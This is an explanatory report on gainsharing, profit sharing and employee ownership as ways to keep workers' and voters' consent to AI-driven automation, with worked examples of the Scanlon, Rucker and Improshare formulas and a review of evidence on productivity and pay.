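# Gainsharing and Public Consent to Rapid AI-Driven Automation

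## What gainsharing is and what it is being asked to do

Gainsharing pays a group of workers, on top of their wages, a set part of the savings or extra output they help produce. A formula compares the group's present performance with its past performance and turns the improvement into a bonus. American manufacturers have run such plans since the 1930s, mostly to lower costs at a particular plant and improve relations on the shop floor. Gainsharing is now being considered for a larger purpose, which is to maintain public support for AI if it raises output fast, partly by taking over tasks that people now do for a living. It is an open question whether paying workers a share would keep their support, or that of voters, most of whom work for some other employer or do not work at all.

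Employers and AI developers have both started to suggest how the gains from AI might be shared. Burleigh (2026), in *Companies are cashing in on AI productivity gains*, reported in October that personnel chiefs were asking who should benefit, and that some bosses thought workers deserved a share. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out proposals with the stated aim of spreading the prosperity from advanced AI to everyone. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*, these include a "benefits bonus" tied to productivity gains and a trial of the 32-hour week with no loss of pay. The Decoder, a technology news site, also lists a sovereign wealth fund that would send proceeds from AI growth directly to citizens. Unlike the bonus, which would go to people on a company's payroll, the fund would also reach people who had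 lost their jobs.

### Gainsharing, profit sharing and employee ownership

People often use "gainsharing" loosely for any bonus that rises when the company does well. These bonuses differ in what triggers the payment and how long it takes to arrive, and those differences may affect how a worker views a new machine.

| | What triggers a payment | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gainsharing | Labour cost or hours per unit of output fall below a past level | Usually everyone at one plant or unit | Weekly or monthly |
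| Profit sharing | The company makes a profit, whatever the cause | Employees of the company, as the plan defines them | After the accounting period, in cash or into a retirement account |
| Employee ownership | The worker holds shares, and the shares have value | Depends on the scheme; some reach all staff, others mainly the better paid | Often at retirement or on leaving |

The entries for gainsharing come from *Productivity Sharing Programs* (1981), a staff study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing agency of the US Congress. GAO interviewed 36 firms that ran gainsharing plans. Smaller firms tended to cover nearly everybody, including supervisors and office staff, while large corporations usually confined the plan to one or two plants.

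Profit sharing is less closely tied to what workers do. Profits move with prices, interest rates and the quality of the company's decisions, so a department can double its output in a year when there is no profit to share. IZA World of Labor's research review *Profit sharing* gives three reasons employers adopt it: to make the wage bill fall in bad years, to attract and keep good staff, and to encourage effort. If the first reason is the real one, the bonus replaces wages the firm would otherwise have paid, and workers have swapped safe pay for risky pay instead of gaining a share on top of their wages.

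Both kinds of bonus run into the free-rider problem, because each worker makes all of the extra effort but gets only a small share of the result. In a plant of 100 people on equal pay, with three-quarters of savings going to the staff, a worker whose extra effort saves $100 receives 75 cents. In a company of 10,000, the same worker would receive less than a penny. This is one reason to run a plan at the level of a plant, where people can at least see who is working hard. It may also affect how unions see these plans. Most unions oppose profit sharing, according to IZA World of Labor, yet almost 90 percent of GAO's gainsharing firms had unions at the sites with the plans. However, GAO found those firms through consultants and productivity organizations, so they are not a fair sample of American industry.

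The most common form of broad-based employee ownership in the United States is the employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP, a retirement plan that holds the employer's shares. Blasi and Kruse (2025), in *Employee Ownership and ESOPs*, describe the usual case, in which a company sets up an ESOP to buy a retiring owner's shares on credit. As the company repays the loan from its income over several years, the plan credits shares to each employee's account. Workers normally put in no money of their own, and they receive the market value of their shares when they retire or leave. So an ESOP can pay something to a worker displaced by a machine, at least for shares already earned, whereas a gainsharing bonus normally stops when the job ends.

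### The Scanlon, Rucker and Improshare plans

Joseph Scanlon, an official of the steelworkers' union, developed the best-known gainsharing plan in the 1930s to save a failing company. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971), he rejected individual incentives because he thought they bred secrecy and set workers against one another. His plan combines a formula with a set of committees. Elected workers meet their department's supervisors at least monthly to review suggestions for cutting costs or improving quality, and a higher committee considers the expensive ones. Management keeps the right to reject suggestions. Workers normally vote to adopt the plan for a trial year.

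The formula starts from a base ratio, the past labour cost per dollar of output. In GAO's example, a plant's payroll came to 20 percent of the value of production over an earlier period. The plant then produces $1,000,000 worth of goods in a month, for which the base ratio allows a labour cost of $200,000. Actual labour cost is $160,000, so the bonus pool is $40,000. Under the usual Scanlon split, the company keeps 25 percent, or $10,000, and the workers divide $30,000, which adds nearly 19 percent to that month's pay.

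The workers' cheque is usually smaller than this, because most plans hold back a reserve for bad months. Among the firms GAO interviewed, 20 kept a reserve, of between 5 and 33 percent. Suppose the plant sets aside 20 percent of the pool before the split. That leaves $32,000, of which workers receive $24,000, or 15 percent of pay. If payroll exceeds its allowance by $5,000 the next month, the reserve covers the loss and wages do not change. Any reserve left in December is paid out as a year-end bonus. Parker Pen paid Scanlon bonuses in 142 of 168 months and none in the other 26, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and its yearly averages ranged from 5.5 to 20 percent.

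An obvious weakness of the formula is that it measures output in dollars. If the plant raises its selling prices by 10 percent, the same goods are worth $1,100,000, the allowance rises to $220,000, and the pool grows by $20,000 even though nobody has worked differently. Falling prices shrink the pool and can wipe out the bonus even when the workforce has improved. Some firms adjust for price changes, but fewer people on the shop floor can check the adjusted formula.

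Allen Rucker also devised his plan during the Depression, after noticing that payroll stayed a steady share of what he called production value, which is sales, adjusted for inventory, minus the cost of materials and services from outside suppliers. In GAO's illustration, a firm has $1,000,000 of output and spends $500,000 on materials, which leaves $500,000 of production value. Payroll is $300,000, so the standard is 60 percent. If workers cut the materials bill by $50,000 by wasting less, production value rises to $550,000, the allowance for labour rises to $330,000, and $30,000 is available as bonus. The basic Scanlon formula would have paid nothing for the same saving, since it compares only payroll and sales. Rucker plans cover everyone but top executives, and consultants do not install one where five to seven years of accounts show no stable ratio.

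Improshare, short for "improved productivity through sharing", dates from the 1970s and is the work of Mitchell Fein, an industrial engineer. It drops dollars altogether and counts hours. Kaufman (1998), in *The Effects of Gain Sharing on the Basic Wage*, gives the rule:

bonus rate = ½ × (output per hour now − output per hour in the base period) ÷ output per hour in the base period

If output per hour is 5 percent above the base, everyone in the plan gets a bonus of 2.5 percent of pay. If it is below the base, there is no bonus, but wages do not fall. In GAO's example, a plant that makes two products took 2,280 hours to produce output that would have taken 2,880 hours at the base-period standard. Workers are credited with half of the 600 hours saved. Those 300 hours are 13.2 percent of the hours they worked, so they get a bonus of 13.2 percent of pay. Kaufman's rule gives the same answer,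 since output per hour rose 26.3 percent and the bonus is half of that.

Improshare has practical attractions. Workers can follow the calculation, the bonus depends on hours, which they can partly control, rather than on prices, and management need not open its books. It also does without the committees that Scanlon thought essential, and most Improshare plans are introduced without a vote. Its results are therefore closer to a test of money alone, whereas a Scanlon plan also gives workers a say in how the work changes, which makes it hard to tell whether the money or the say explains a plan's success.

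All of these formulas need a rule for new equipment, because a machine can cut hours per unit without any extra effort from the staff. Plans differ in how far they reset the base when that happens, and this largely determines how much of a machine's savings the workers receive.

### How common sharing is now

Nobody seems to keep a current count of formula plans like these. In 1981 GAO estimated that about 1,000 American firms had one. Kaufman found 273 companies and divisions that had adopted Improshare between 1978 and April 1988. Recent evidence comes from surveys, whose questions are broader and whose results conflict.

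Blasi and Kruse pooled the 2014, 2018 and 2022 rounds of the General Social Survey and found that 26 percent of employees outside ESOPs reported gainsharing and 34 percent reported profit sharing. Among employees in ESOPs, the figures were 53 and 71 percent. The raw 2022 answers give a lower figure for gainsharing. That year, 921 workers answered yes or no when asked whether they were eligible for any performance-based pay (*extrapay*), and 322 said yes. Of those 322, 181 said the amount depended on the results of their workgroup or department (*deptperf*), and 242 said it depended on company profits or performance (*compperf*). Those are about 20 and 26 percent of the 921, before any weighting to match the population.

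The official figures are far lower. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What types of nonproduction bonuses are available to workers?*, 6 percent of private-sector workers had access to cash profit-sharing bonuses in March 2026, including 8 percent in production, transport and warehouse-type jobs and 2 percent in service jobs. Gainsharing is not listed as a category. Definitions explain part of the gap. The 6 percent leaves out profit shares that go into retirement accounts, while a bank clerk whose annual bonus depends loosely on the department's results that year could truthfully answer yes to the General Social Survey. If gainsharing is defined strictly, as a formula with a base and a fixed split, the share of workers who have it is probably well below 20 percent.

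The sums are also modest. All the bonuses the Bureau counts, from profit shares to holiday and referral payments, made up 2.9 percent of private-sector compensation in March 2026. Share ownership is more widespread but very uneven. About 13 percent of American families hold stock in an employer, and *Federal Data/Datasets on Employee Share Ownership* (Blasi and Kruse, 2024) reports an average holding of $119,628 and a median of $5,000. If AI raised the employer's share price by a fifth, a family with the median holding would gain only $1,000.

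### Effort, acceptance of machines, and support outside the plan

Claims for gainsharing tend to combine effects that need separate evidence. In a 1960 assessment summarized by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the economist Sumner Slichter and his associates credited Scanlon plans with a better pace of work, more interest in quality, and workers more willing to accept technological change. Output per hour can show a better pace of work. Evidence on whether workers accept new technology would be how they respond when management proposes equipment that needs fewer of them, whether by helping to install it, voting for it, bargaining over it or striking.

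One of GAO's cases shows that a gainsharing bonus may not be enough to win workers' consent. A manufacturer with sales of over $600 million started a plan in one division, and bonuses averaged 9 percent. Soon afterwards the company ran into large expenses elsewhere, moved money out of the division and laid people off. The remaining workers feared that raising output under the plan would eliminate their own jobs. The plan lost credibility, and the company dropped it about six months after it began. This is a single case and did not involve automation, but automation provokes the same fear.

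The formula gives them some reason. Suppose the Scanlon plant's $200,000 allowance represents 40 people at $5,000 a month. Payroll can drop to $160,000 because the same staff work fewer paid hours or because eight of them are gone. The pool is $40,000 either way. In the second case, the remaining 32 share $30,000, about $940 each, and the eight get nothing. Gainsharing pays people who keep their jobs, so it does not compensate for displacement, meaning the loss of a job because its tasks are now done another way, or for the lasting fall in earnings that often follows.

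People outside the plant decide elections and write laws. They include the eight who left, workers at competitors that lose business to the automated plant, and a much larger number who have no connection with it. Roughly three-quarters of employees outside ESOPs report having no gainsharing of any kind. Backlash, meaning organized opposition through strikes, votes, legislation or refusal to cooperate, can come from any of these people, and a bonus at someone else's workplace pays them nothing. Sharing the gains can change how they vote only through a public payment, such as the proposed wealth fund, or through their sense that the automating firms are treating other people fairly.

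## Why a share of the gains might win consent to new machines, and when it would not

A gainsharing bonus gives workers a reason to welcome a machine only if the machine raises the bonus, which depends on whether the firm changes the base ratio. If the firm leaves the base alone, equipment that cuts labour hours raises the bonus just as harder work would. If the firm lowers the base to match, the saving no longer counts toward the bonus and the firm keeps all of it.

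### How plans treat new equipment

Suppose a new machine in the Scanlon plant described earlier cuts the monthly payroll from $200,000 to $160,000 without anyone working harder. If the base stays at 20 percent, the workers get $30,000 of the $40,000 saved. If management lowers it to 16 percent, there is no bonus pool.

Firms have a fair reason to lower the base, since the basic formula ignores what the machine costs. If this one costs $25,000 a month to lease, it leaves the plant $15,000 a month better off. But under the old base the company would keep only $10,000 of the labour saving, so after paying for the lease it would lose $15,000 a month, and it would not take the machine. GAO describes the company's share of a Scanlon pool as partly a contribution to capital spending, but here that share covers only 40 percent of the lease. A plan that never adjusted its base would discourage automation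 even when the machines would save more than they cost.

Improshare has the most explicit rule. According to Kaufman, after a significant change in technology or the purchase of equipment costing more than $15,000, the firm may revise the base so that it keeps 90 percent of the labour saving, which cuts the workers' share from the usual 50 percent to 10. If a machine lets a plant make in 1,800 hours a week what used to need 2,400, an unadjusted plan would credit workers with 300 of the 600 hours saved, a bonus of 16.7 percent. Under the equipment rule they would get 60 hours, or 3.3 percent. The threshold is also low. In the early 1980s, $15,000 was roughly a year's pay for an American factory worker, so many machines that could replace a worker would have cost more.

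According to Kaufman, new equipment has little effect on the Improshare bonus because the firm takes most of the savings out of the calculation. Some descriptions of the plan could be misread to mean that workers keep their half of whatever a machine saves. GAO wrote that technology and capital equipment do not affect the plan, and the management consultants Recardo and Pricone write in their guide *Is Gainsharing for You?* that they affect it only minimally.

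Scanlon plans vary more. According to GAO, some change the permitted payroll percentage whenever the company makes a major investment. Recardo and Pricone describe several ways of setting a base. A permanent base stays fixed for the life of the plan, while managers periodically reset a dynamic base to the level the workforce has just reached. A rolling base is the average of recent weeks, typically four to six. When new technology makes past figures useless, managers may set a target instead. The table applies these methods to the machine that saves 600 hours a week, assuming savings are split evenly.

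| Treatment of the base | Hours credited to workers |
|---|---|
| Permanent, no adjustment | 300 every week while the plan lasts |
| Improshare's equipment rule | 60 every week while the plan lasts |
| Reset once a year | 300 a week until the next reset, then none |
| Four-week rolling average | 750 in total, over the first four weeks |
| New target equal to the machine's performance | None |

Under the rolling average, the base falls by a quarter of the saving each week, so workers get credit for 300, 225, 150 and 75 hours in successive weeks, and none after that.

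A gainsharing plan may leave out the gains from large investments. In *Gainsharing*, a 1996 article for managers that draws on research at more than 100 American and British firms, Schuster writes that most formulas can absorb small improvements in equipment. He advises companies expecting unusually large investments to make them before starting a plan, particularly if they will cut jobs. This is sensible advice for keeping the measurements reliable, but a company that follows it will automate and shrink its workforce before offering the remaining workers a share of later savings.

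A firm can also charge the cost of its machines to the bonus pool instead of resetting the base. *International Differences in Lean Production, Productivity, and Employee Attitudes* (Helper and Kleiner, 2009) studied an auto-parts maker that introduced gainsharing while it was automating assembly. At first the bonus depended only on productivity, defects and customer satisfaction, which managers thought workers could influence, but managers later added material and capital costs. By then, one plant's controller told the researchers, only three people in the company understood the calculation. Charging for capital is fairer in principle than a full reset, because workers share in whatever the machine saves beyond its own cost, but it is much harder for them to check.

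How many plans follow each method is unknown. Under most of the published rules and advice, the more labour an investment saves, the less of the saving goes into the workers' bonus.

### Whether the bonus is worth the risk

A worker deciding whether to support a machine can compare the bonus with the danger of losing the job. Let B be the value today of all the extra bonus the worker will collect by staying, L the loss from displacement, and p the chance of displacement. Supporting the machine pays if

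(1 − p) × B > p × L

The two sides are equal when p = B ÷ (B + L). A worker who cares only about expected income should say yes if the chance of displacement is below this level.

An 8 percent bonus on pay of $60,000 is $4,800 a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, ten years of the bonus is worth about $37,000 today, and three years about $13,000.

Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, give widely used American estimates of L. They followed the earnings of men who lost a job in a mass layoff after several years in it. Over the next 20 years, again discounted at 5 percent, the men lost an average of 1.4 years of their former pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. On pay of $60,000, those losses are $84,000 and $168,000. They are this large because earnings stay low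 long after people find new work.

| How long the bonus lasts | B | Break-even chance, low unemployment | Break-even chance, high unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | $37,000 | 31% | 18% |
| Three years | $13,000 | 13% | 7% |
| One year | $4,600 | 5% | 3% |

Ten years of payouts is an optimistic assumption. According to Schuster, many plans end within five years, and a plan that resets its base every year pays workers for the gains from any given machine for a year at most.

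In the Scanlon plant the machine removed eight of 40 jobs, so each worker faces a 20 percent chance of losing their job if nobody knows who will go. An 8 percent bonus would justify that risk if it lasted about five years when jobs are easy to find, or about twelve when they are not. If the plant had left its base unchanged, the 32 who stayed would each get about $940 a month, nearly 19 percent of pay. Over ten years, that bonus would justify a risk of up to 51 percent when jobs are easy to find and 34 percent when they are not, so the machine is a good bet for everyone. Under Improshare's equipment rule, the 32 would share $4,000 a month instead of $30,000, or $125 each. That would justify a risk of only 12 percent when jobs are easy to find and 6 percent when they are not, so the same machine is a bad bet. An accounting rule that few workers are likely to have read can therefore determine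 whether automation is in their interest.

These figures rest on the strong assumptions that displacement happens at once, that everyone loses the same amount, and that workers do not mind risk. Most people would want extra compensation for risking an uninsurable loss of one to three years' pay, so the real thresholds are probably lower. The calculation also treats the bonus as an addition to wages, but Kaufman found that each 1 percent of first-year bonus was associated with a basic wage about 0.5 percent lower after two years. That estimate comes from fewer than 40 firms and was not robust, but if half the bonus did come out of wages, the ten-year thresholds would fall from 31 and 18 percent to about 18 and 10 percent.

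By contrast, the assumption that refusing the machine makes the job safe may set the thresholds too low, because a competitor could automate and take the orders. If refusal leaves a 10 percent chance of losing the job anyway, the ten-year thresholds rise to 38 and 26 percent. This fits Schuster's remark that layoffs are much less of an obstacle to gainsharing when a company is fighting to survive.

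An employer can win consent by raising the bonus or by reducing the risk of displacement. Raising the bonus is expensive, since offsetting a one-in-five risk with a three-year bonus would take 13 percent of wages in good times and 26 percent in bad. If the eight jobs disappear through retirement and voluntary departures, the risk is zero and even a small bonus is enough. Schuster lists ways for a firm to absorb higher output without layoffs, including working through a backlog of orders, relying on attrition, and cutting overtime it has planned but not yet announced. He recommends great caution about gainsharing where higher productivity leads directly to a layoff.

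### Whether the firm will keep paying

Workers have to decide whether to accept a machine before it arrives, but the firm pays the bonus afterwards. The firm needs their cooperation to install the machine. Once the machine is running, a refusal costs the firm much less, and it could keep the bonus money for itself. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise that both sides would like to make is worth little because one of them will later have a reason to break it. A worker who sees an even chance that the bonus will never arrive should value it at half the promised amount, which lowers the ten-year thresholds to 18 and 10 percent, just as the wage offset did.

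Before gainsharing, workers on piece rates held back because they expected management to raise the standard once they had shown what they could do. GAO notes that Frederick Halsey, who designed one of the early bonus systems, recognized this problem. Workers under such individual incentives also often resisted new equipment because they feared it would reduce their earnings. Resetting a gainsharing base after a good year affects a whole plant the way raising the standard affects workers on piece rates.

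Kaufman describes how a firm could take the gain back without breaking any agreement. When the plan starts, the contract holds the basic wage steady, so workers who put in more effort earn more and are better off. At the next contract, the firm can offer a lower wage than it would otherwise have paid, leaving its workers only as well off as they would be elsewhere. Their total pay is still higher than before the plan, but the increase only makes up for the extra effort. In this model, competition between employers stops the firm from offering even less. Workers with bargaining power may keep more of the gain, and Kaufman's estimates suggest that the reduction in wages was smaller in unionized firms, though the samples are very small.

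Honest adjustments can do nearly as much harm as broken promises, because workers cannot easily tell the two apart. *The Scanlon Plantwide Incentive Plan*, a case study of the manufacturer DeSoto, explains that when raw-material prices moved quickly, management had to adjust the ratio to keep it in line with real productivity, but constant changes would wear away employees' trust. Recardo and Pricone write that companies usually modify plans because of changes in products or investment in new technology, and that employees then tend to suspect a hidden agenda. At one company in Schuster's article, management abruptly took white-collar staff out of the formula, and no bonuses followed. The factory workers concluded that management had manipulated the calculation, and through their union gave notice to end the plan.

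Recardo and Pricone suggest writing down in advance who may change the plan, in what circumstances and by what process, and including employees in every review. This helps reduce suspicion, but workers still have little reason to want a machine if the published rule gives the firm 90 percent of the savings. Firms can also commit to protecting jobs, as Kaiser Steel did in 1963 when it combined a share of cost savings with a virtual guarantee of employment.

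### Not knowing who will lose, and losing power

The argument so far assumes that every worker faces the same odds. In practice some know they are safe, and a change that would benefit most workers can be defeated because of who has this knowledge and who doesn't. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991) explained this in *Resistance to Reform*, a paper about why governments often fail to pass economic reforms that would benefit a majority.

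Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company of 100 people votes on a new AI system. If the company adopts it, 55 people will gain $5,000 a year and 45 will lose $2,000, so the group as a whole gains $185,000. If everyone knew whether they would gain or lose, they would approve the system by 55 votes to 45. Now suppose that 45 people know they will gain, while the other 55 know only that ten of them will gain and 45 will lose. The expected result for each of the 55 is (10 × $5,000 − 45 × $2,000) ÷ 55, a loss of about $730 a year, so all 55 vote no and the proposal fails. If management had imposed the system anyway, 55 people would vote to keep it once they knew their own results.

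The winners could solve this by promising to make up each loser's $2,000, which would cost them $90,000 out of gains of $275,000. But they would face no pressure to pay once the system was in, so the commitment problem would return between colleagues. The example also suggests that approval measured after automation may be misleading, because the staff who remain after layoffs to vote on the plan or answer a survey are mostly the ones who gained.

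A gainsharing plan can win majority consent even when some workers are certain to lose their jobs. If layoffs follow seniority and the eight newest of 40 workers will lose their jobs to a machine, the other 32 face no risk and will vote for the plan in return for even a small bonus. The eight will have a strong grievance that they can take to their union, the press or an elected official.

Money may also fail to win consent from groups that fear losing political power. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argued that a ruling group has strong reason to block a technology if it expects to lose power, because it would then have no way to claim a share of the gains. If it loses income but keeps power, it can tax the gains later and has little reason to object. They used this to explain why landed elites held back industry in Russia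 and Austria-Hungary but not in Britain and Germany.

The argument concerns governments, and workers in a single plant rarely have a veto like a ruler's. Still, a union's power rests partly on its ability to stop production. Equipment that lets a few supervisors keep a plant running during a strike weakens every future claim the union makes, including its claim to the bonus. Union members might reasonably refuse an offer that looks generous under the break-even formula and prefer a say in how the firm uses the equipment. A contractual guarantee of the bonus would not fully remove their concern, because contracts expire and the next one depends on the union's bargaining position at the time.

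### What it would take to compensate the people AI replaces

Public payments can reach people whom no workplace plan covers, and the obvious source of money is the people who gain. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model how much money this would take. In their model, AI is a product that workers make. Some workers do tasks that AI can also do. Others build AI and can also do other useful work. A third group, such as doctors and teachers, neither competes with AI nor builds it. Once AI is productive enough to be worth using, it lowers the wages of the workers it can replace, while the third group's wages rise in line with national output and the builders' wages rise faster. Because output grows, there is always enough money in the model to leave everyone better off than before.

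The tax needed to share the gains depends on the goal. If the goal is only to keep replaceable workers at their old wage, the necessary tax rate on builders rises at first and later falls, unless AI takes over all the replaceable work before the rate peaks. If the goal is for both groups to gain in proportion, the rate keeps rising as AI improves.

In a simplified case, half the people are replaceable workers, half are builders, and only builders make AI. Each kind of work accounts for half the cost of final output. Let A be the productivity of AI, set at 1 where firms first find it worth using. Under the model's equations, keeping replaceable workers at their old wage requires a tax rate of (√A − 1) ÷ A, while sharing the gains in proportion requires (1 − 1/A) ÷ 2.

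| Productivity of AI (A) | National output | Replaceable workers' wage before transfers | Builders' wage before tax | Tax on builders to hold the old wage | Tax on builders to share gains in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 106 | 71 | 141 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 125 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 16 | 213 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

The share of the builders' wages needed to cover the gap peaks at 25 percent, in the fifth column, then falls because their wages grow faster than the gap. But the payment to each replaceable worker keeps growing, from 29 percent of the old wage when A is 2 to 75 percent when A is 16. By then these workers depend on the transfer for most of their income. Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning implies that they would be unwise to let the technology spread without some lasting power over the tax.

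In this model, retraining replaceable workers as builders puts more people on the higher wage but leaves the gap between the two wages unchanged. During the transition, that gap depends on how AI is made and how productive it is, not on how many people do each job.

The model probably makes compensation look easier than it would be, because it assumes that everyone stays employed, with displaced people only earning less, and that taxes do not discourage anyone from working. It also assumes that the government collects the money and passes it on.

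Jackson and Kanik find that if one company controls AI, it charges more, which slows adoption. Wages then diverge less, but there is also less extra output to share. Early on, the company's profits grow more slowly than the losses of the workers AI replaces, and a tax on those profits cannot make up the losses without an additional tax on the builders. Later, the profits are large enough on their own. If a public wealth fund of the kind OpenAI has proposed drew only on AI companies' profits, it could therefore fall short in the first years of displacement, when governments would be asking people to accept the technology.

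## Evaluations of gainsharing and profit-sharing plans: productivity, pay and labour relations

A bonus is a poor return for accepting automation if the plan yields little, the employer takes the money back out of wages, or the plan ends after a few years. Researchers have studied all three problems, though far more thoroughly for profit sharing than for gainsharing. Most relied on companies that had chosen to adopt a plan and were willing to discuss it.

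### Output under gainsharing

GAO sought interviews with 78 firms that it thought had gainsharing plans. It interviewed 54 firms: 36 with plans, nine that were considering one or had turned one down, and nine that used other incentives. Of the 36, 24 supplied financial figures, and their savings averaged almost 17 percent of workforce cost. Savings differed little by firm size, averaging 17.3 percent at the 13 firms with sales below $100 million and 16.4 percent at the 11 larger ones.

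Firms whose plans had run for more than five years saved almost 23 percent, against 8.5 percent for the rest. Plans may improve with age, but a plan that saves nothing is unlikely to last five years, so the older group had already lost most of its failures. Some failures may also be missing from the newer group's figures. The overall average of 17 percent implies that about 14 of the 24 firms that gave figures had older plans. GAO interviewed only 14 firms with older plans, so nearly all of them gave figures, compared with only about ten of the 22 with newer plans. Some of the newer plans had too short a record to report, but firms with disappointing results also had the least reason to share them.

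One plant of 360 employees, which reported savings of 77.4 percent over five years, also raises the average. Without it, the average is about 14 percent. Only nine firms said they had ever checked where their savings came from, and four of those could produce documents.

Kaufman (1992), in *The Effects of Improshare on Productivity*, analysed 112 replies to a questionnaire sent in 1988 to every known user of Improshare, a plan that pays workers for half of the hours they save. The median rise in productivity was about 8 percent in the first year. The cumulative gain reached 17.5 percent by the third year, then levelled off. A sizable part of it came from fewer defects and less downtime, which workers on the floor can influence. Larger firms gained less. In his later paper on wages, Kaufman estimates that the first-year gain falls by about half a percentage point for every 10 percent more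 employees. At that rate, doubling the workforce would lower the first-year gain by three or four points, nearly half of the median, roughly as expected if free riding grows with the size of the group.

The questionnaire went only to users, so there are no firms without a plan to compare them with. If output per hour in these plants would have grown by 3 percent a year anyway, that growth would account for about 9 percent over three years, or half of the reported 17.5 percent gain. Firms that adopted Improshare also tended to be in financial difficulty or losing ground to competitors, and some struggling plants recover whatever they do. Plants that started after 1985 or gave up early had no third year to report, so the 17.5 percent covers only plans that lasted. Improshare probably raised output, but by much less than 17.5 percent.

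### Output under profit sharing

The statistical evidence on profit sharing is better, because researchers can match company accounts with information about which companies have a plan. Martin Weitzman and Douglas Kruse reviewed 16 such studies in 1990 and found a positive effect on productivity. Doucouliagos, Laroche and colleagues (2018) object in *Where Does Profit Sharing Work Best?* that this review gave imprecise estimates as much weight as precise ones.

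In *Profit Sharing: Does It Make a Difference?* (1993), Kruse surveyed 500 publicly traded American companies, half of which had profit sharing for employees below top management. He tried to match the two halves by industry and followed their accounts from 1970 to 1991. Adopting a plan was associated with a 3.5 to 5 percent rise in productivity, which persisted without growing or fading. Small companies and those that paid profit shares in cash gained more. The results varied widely between companies, and Kruse found very little evidence of how the effect came about. For instance, companies that shared more information with their staff did not clearly gain more from profit sharing. He also found that companies were more likely to adopt a plan when their profit margins and share prices were rising, so some of the success seen in simple comparisons may have preceded the plans.

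The widest summary, *Is Profit Sharing Productive?* (Doucouliagos, Laroche and colleagues, 2020), pooled 355 estimates from 56 studies and found that profit sharing is associated with higher productivity on average. The 2018 version, with 313 estimates, reports the size of the link as a partial correlation, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely profit sharing and productivity move together after controlling for other influences, such as the amount of machinery. The weighted average for ordinary companies was 0.043, which means that profit sharing accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in productivity left after those controls. The average for worker cooperatives was 0.253, but only six studies covered them.

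These correlations are hard to convert into percentage gains because many of the studies do not report enough data. In a Deakin University press release, *Profit-sharing could help boost productivity, wage growth* (2019), Doucouliagos put the average American gain at about 9 percent. Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar (2023), in *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms*, read the same literature as typically showing 3 to 5 percent for plans that firms adopt by choice. Kruse's estimate falls in the lower range, and the press release does not explain the higher figure, so 3 to 5 percent seems the better summary of the published research. In a plant of 100 people, that equals the output of three to five more workers.

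Published results may still overstate the plans' benefits. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. If researchers or journals hold back the disappointing ones, the remaining small studies will show larger effects than the big ones. Doucouliagos and colleagues found this pattern. The simple average of the correlations for ordinary companies was 0.091, and they estimated that selective reporting or small-sample bias could account for at least 0.07 of this, and possibly all of it.

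They nonetheless conclude that a real effect exists. They estimate that a well-designed study should find a correlation of about 0.07 in the United States, Germany and Japan, and roughly zero in Britain. These estimates depend heavily on which methods count as good design. Studies that try to correct for successful firms being more likely to adopt profit sharing report correlations about 0.05 higher than studies that do not, although the correction would be expected to lower them. Struggling firms may in fact be more likely to adopt it, as they were with Improshare, or the corrections may be unreliable.

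### A French law that forced firms to share

A change in French law gives a much cleaner test, because it required firms to share profits. Since 1967 French companies with more than 100 employees have had to pay their staff part of any profit above 5 percent of the owners' equity. In 1991 the government lowered the threshold to 50 employees. Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar compared firms that had 55 to 85 employees just before the change with smaller firms, which remained exempt, and with larger firms, which already shared profits. Before 1991 all three groups had followed parallel trends.

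Productivity in the newly included firms did not change, and on several measures the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than 1 percent in either direction. Nor did sick leave or the chance of working extra hours change. The payments were large enough to notice, since firms with profits above the threshold paid out 10.5 percent of their pre-tax income on average.

Employers evidently did not expect the scheme to pay for itself. Before 1991 there were about 22 percent more firms with 95 to 99 employees than the later pattern would predict, and this excess disappeared once staying below 100 employees no longer exempted a firm. Some managers had limited hiring to avoid the scheme, even though the payments were exempt from payroll tax.

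A scheme required by law might motivate people less than one that managers and workers set up themselves, and the French result concerns profits rather than a plant's own savings. But it avoids most of the selection bias in the other studies, and the gain they report disappears. Other experiments are very scarce. Nimier-David and colleagues knew of only one earlier study with a comparable natural experiment, about bonuses that Continental Airlines introduced in 1995.

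If sharing does not reliably raise output, an employer who offers a share to win consent for a machine is mostly giving away part of what the machine saves. The firm would also lose little output by stopping the payments later, which makes the commitment problem worse. However, the French law did not noticeably reduce investment, so a government can require sharing without necessarily slowing the purchase of equipment, but the effect depends on the scheme's design. Tolentino (2022), discussed by Nimier-David and colleagues, found that investment and productivity fell under a Peruvian scheme that takes a share of all after-tax profits, with no allowance for the owners' capital.

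### What workers received

Most employers say the bonus comes on top of normal pay. Of the 35 firms that answered GAO's question, 13 said wages and benefits for staff on the plan, excluding the bonus, were better than the local norm, 19 said they were about the same and three said they were worse. These are managers' judgements at one point in time, and cannot show what wages would have been without a plan.

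Workers at Kaufman's Improshare firms started further behind, with basic pay averaging 91 percent of the industry figure at the 55 American firms that reported wages. In the first year, the bonus averaged 6.7 percent and raised total pay to about 96 percent of the industry figure, while basic wages barely changed relative to the industry. If the estimate that half the bonus was later offset is right, the average worker was about 3 percent better off after two years. The estimates are sensitive to single firms, however. One firm that paid a 32 percent bonus made it look as though large bonuses pushed wages up, and Kaufman left it out of his main results.

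Kruse found that companies with long-established profit sharing generally paid well above their industry's average, so the profit share was unlikely to be a substitute for wages. In companies that adopted profit sharing during his study, total pay rose by less than the typical profit share, so some of the share probably replaced ordinary pay. A Canadian study summarized by IZA World of Labor found that high-wage workplaces that adopted profit sharing in the early 2000s used it to add to earnings. In low-wage workplaces that adopted it, total earnings were lower than in similar workplaces without a plan one year after adoption, and no higher three years after adoption. Workers there took on the risk of variable pay without earning more, at least until earnings picked up in 2005 and 2006.

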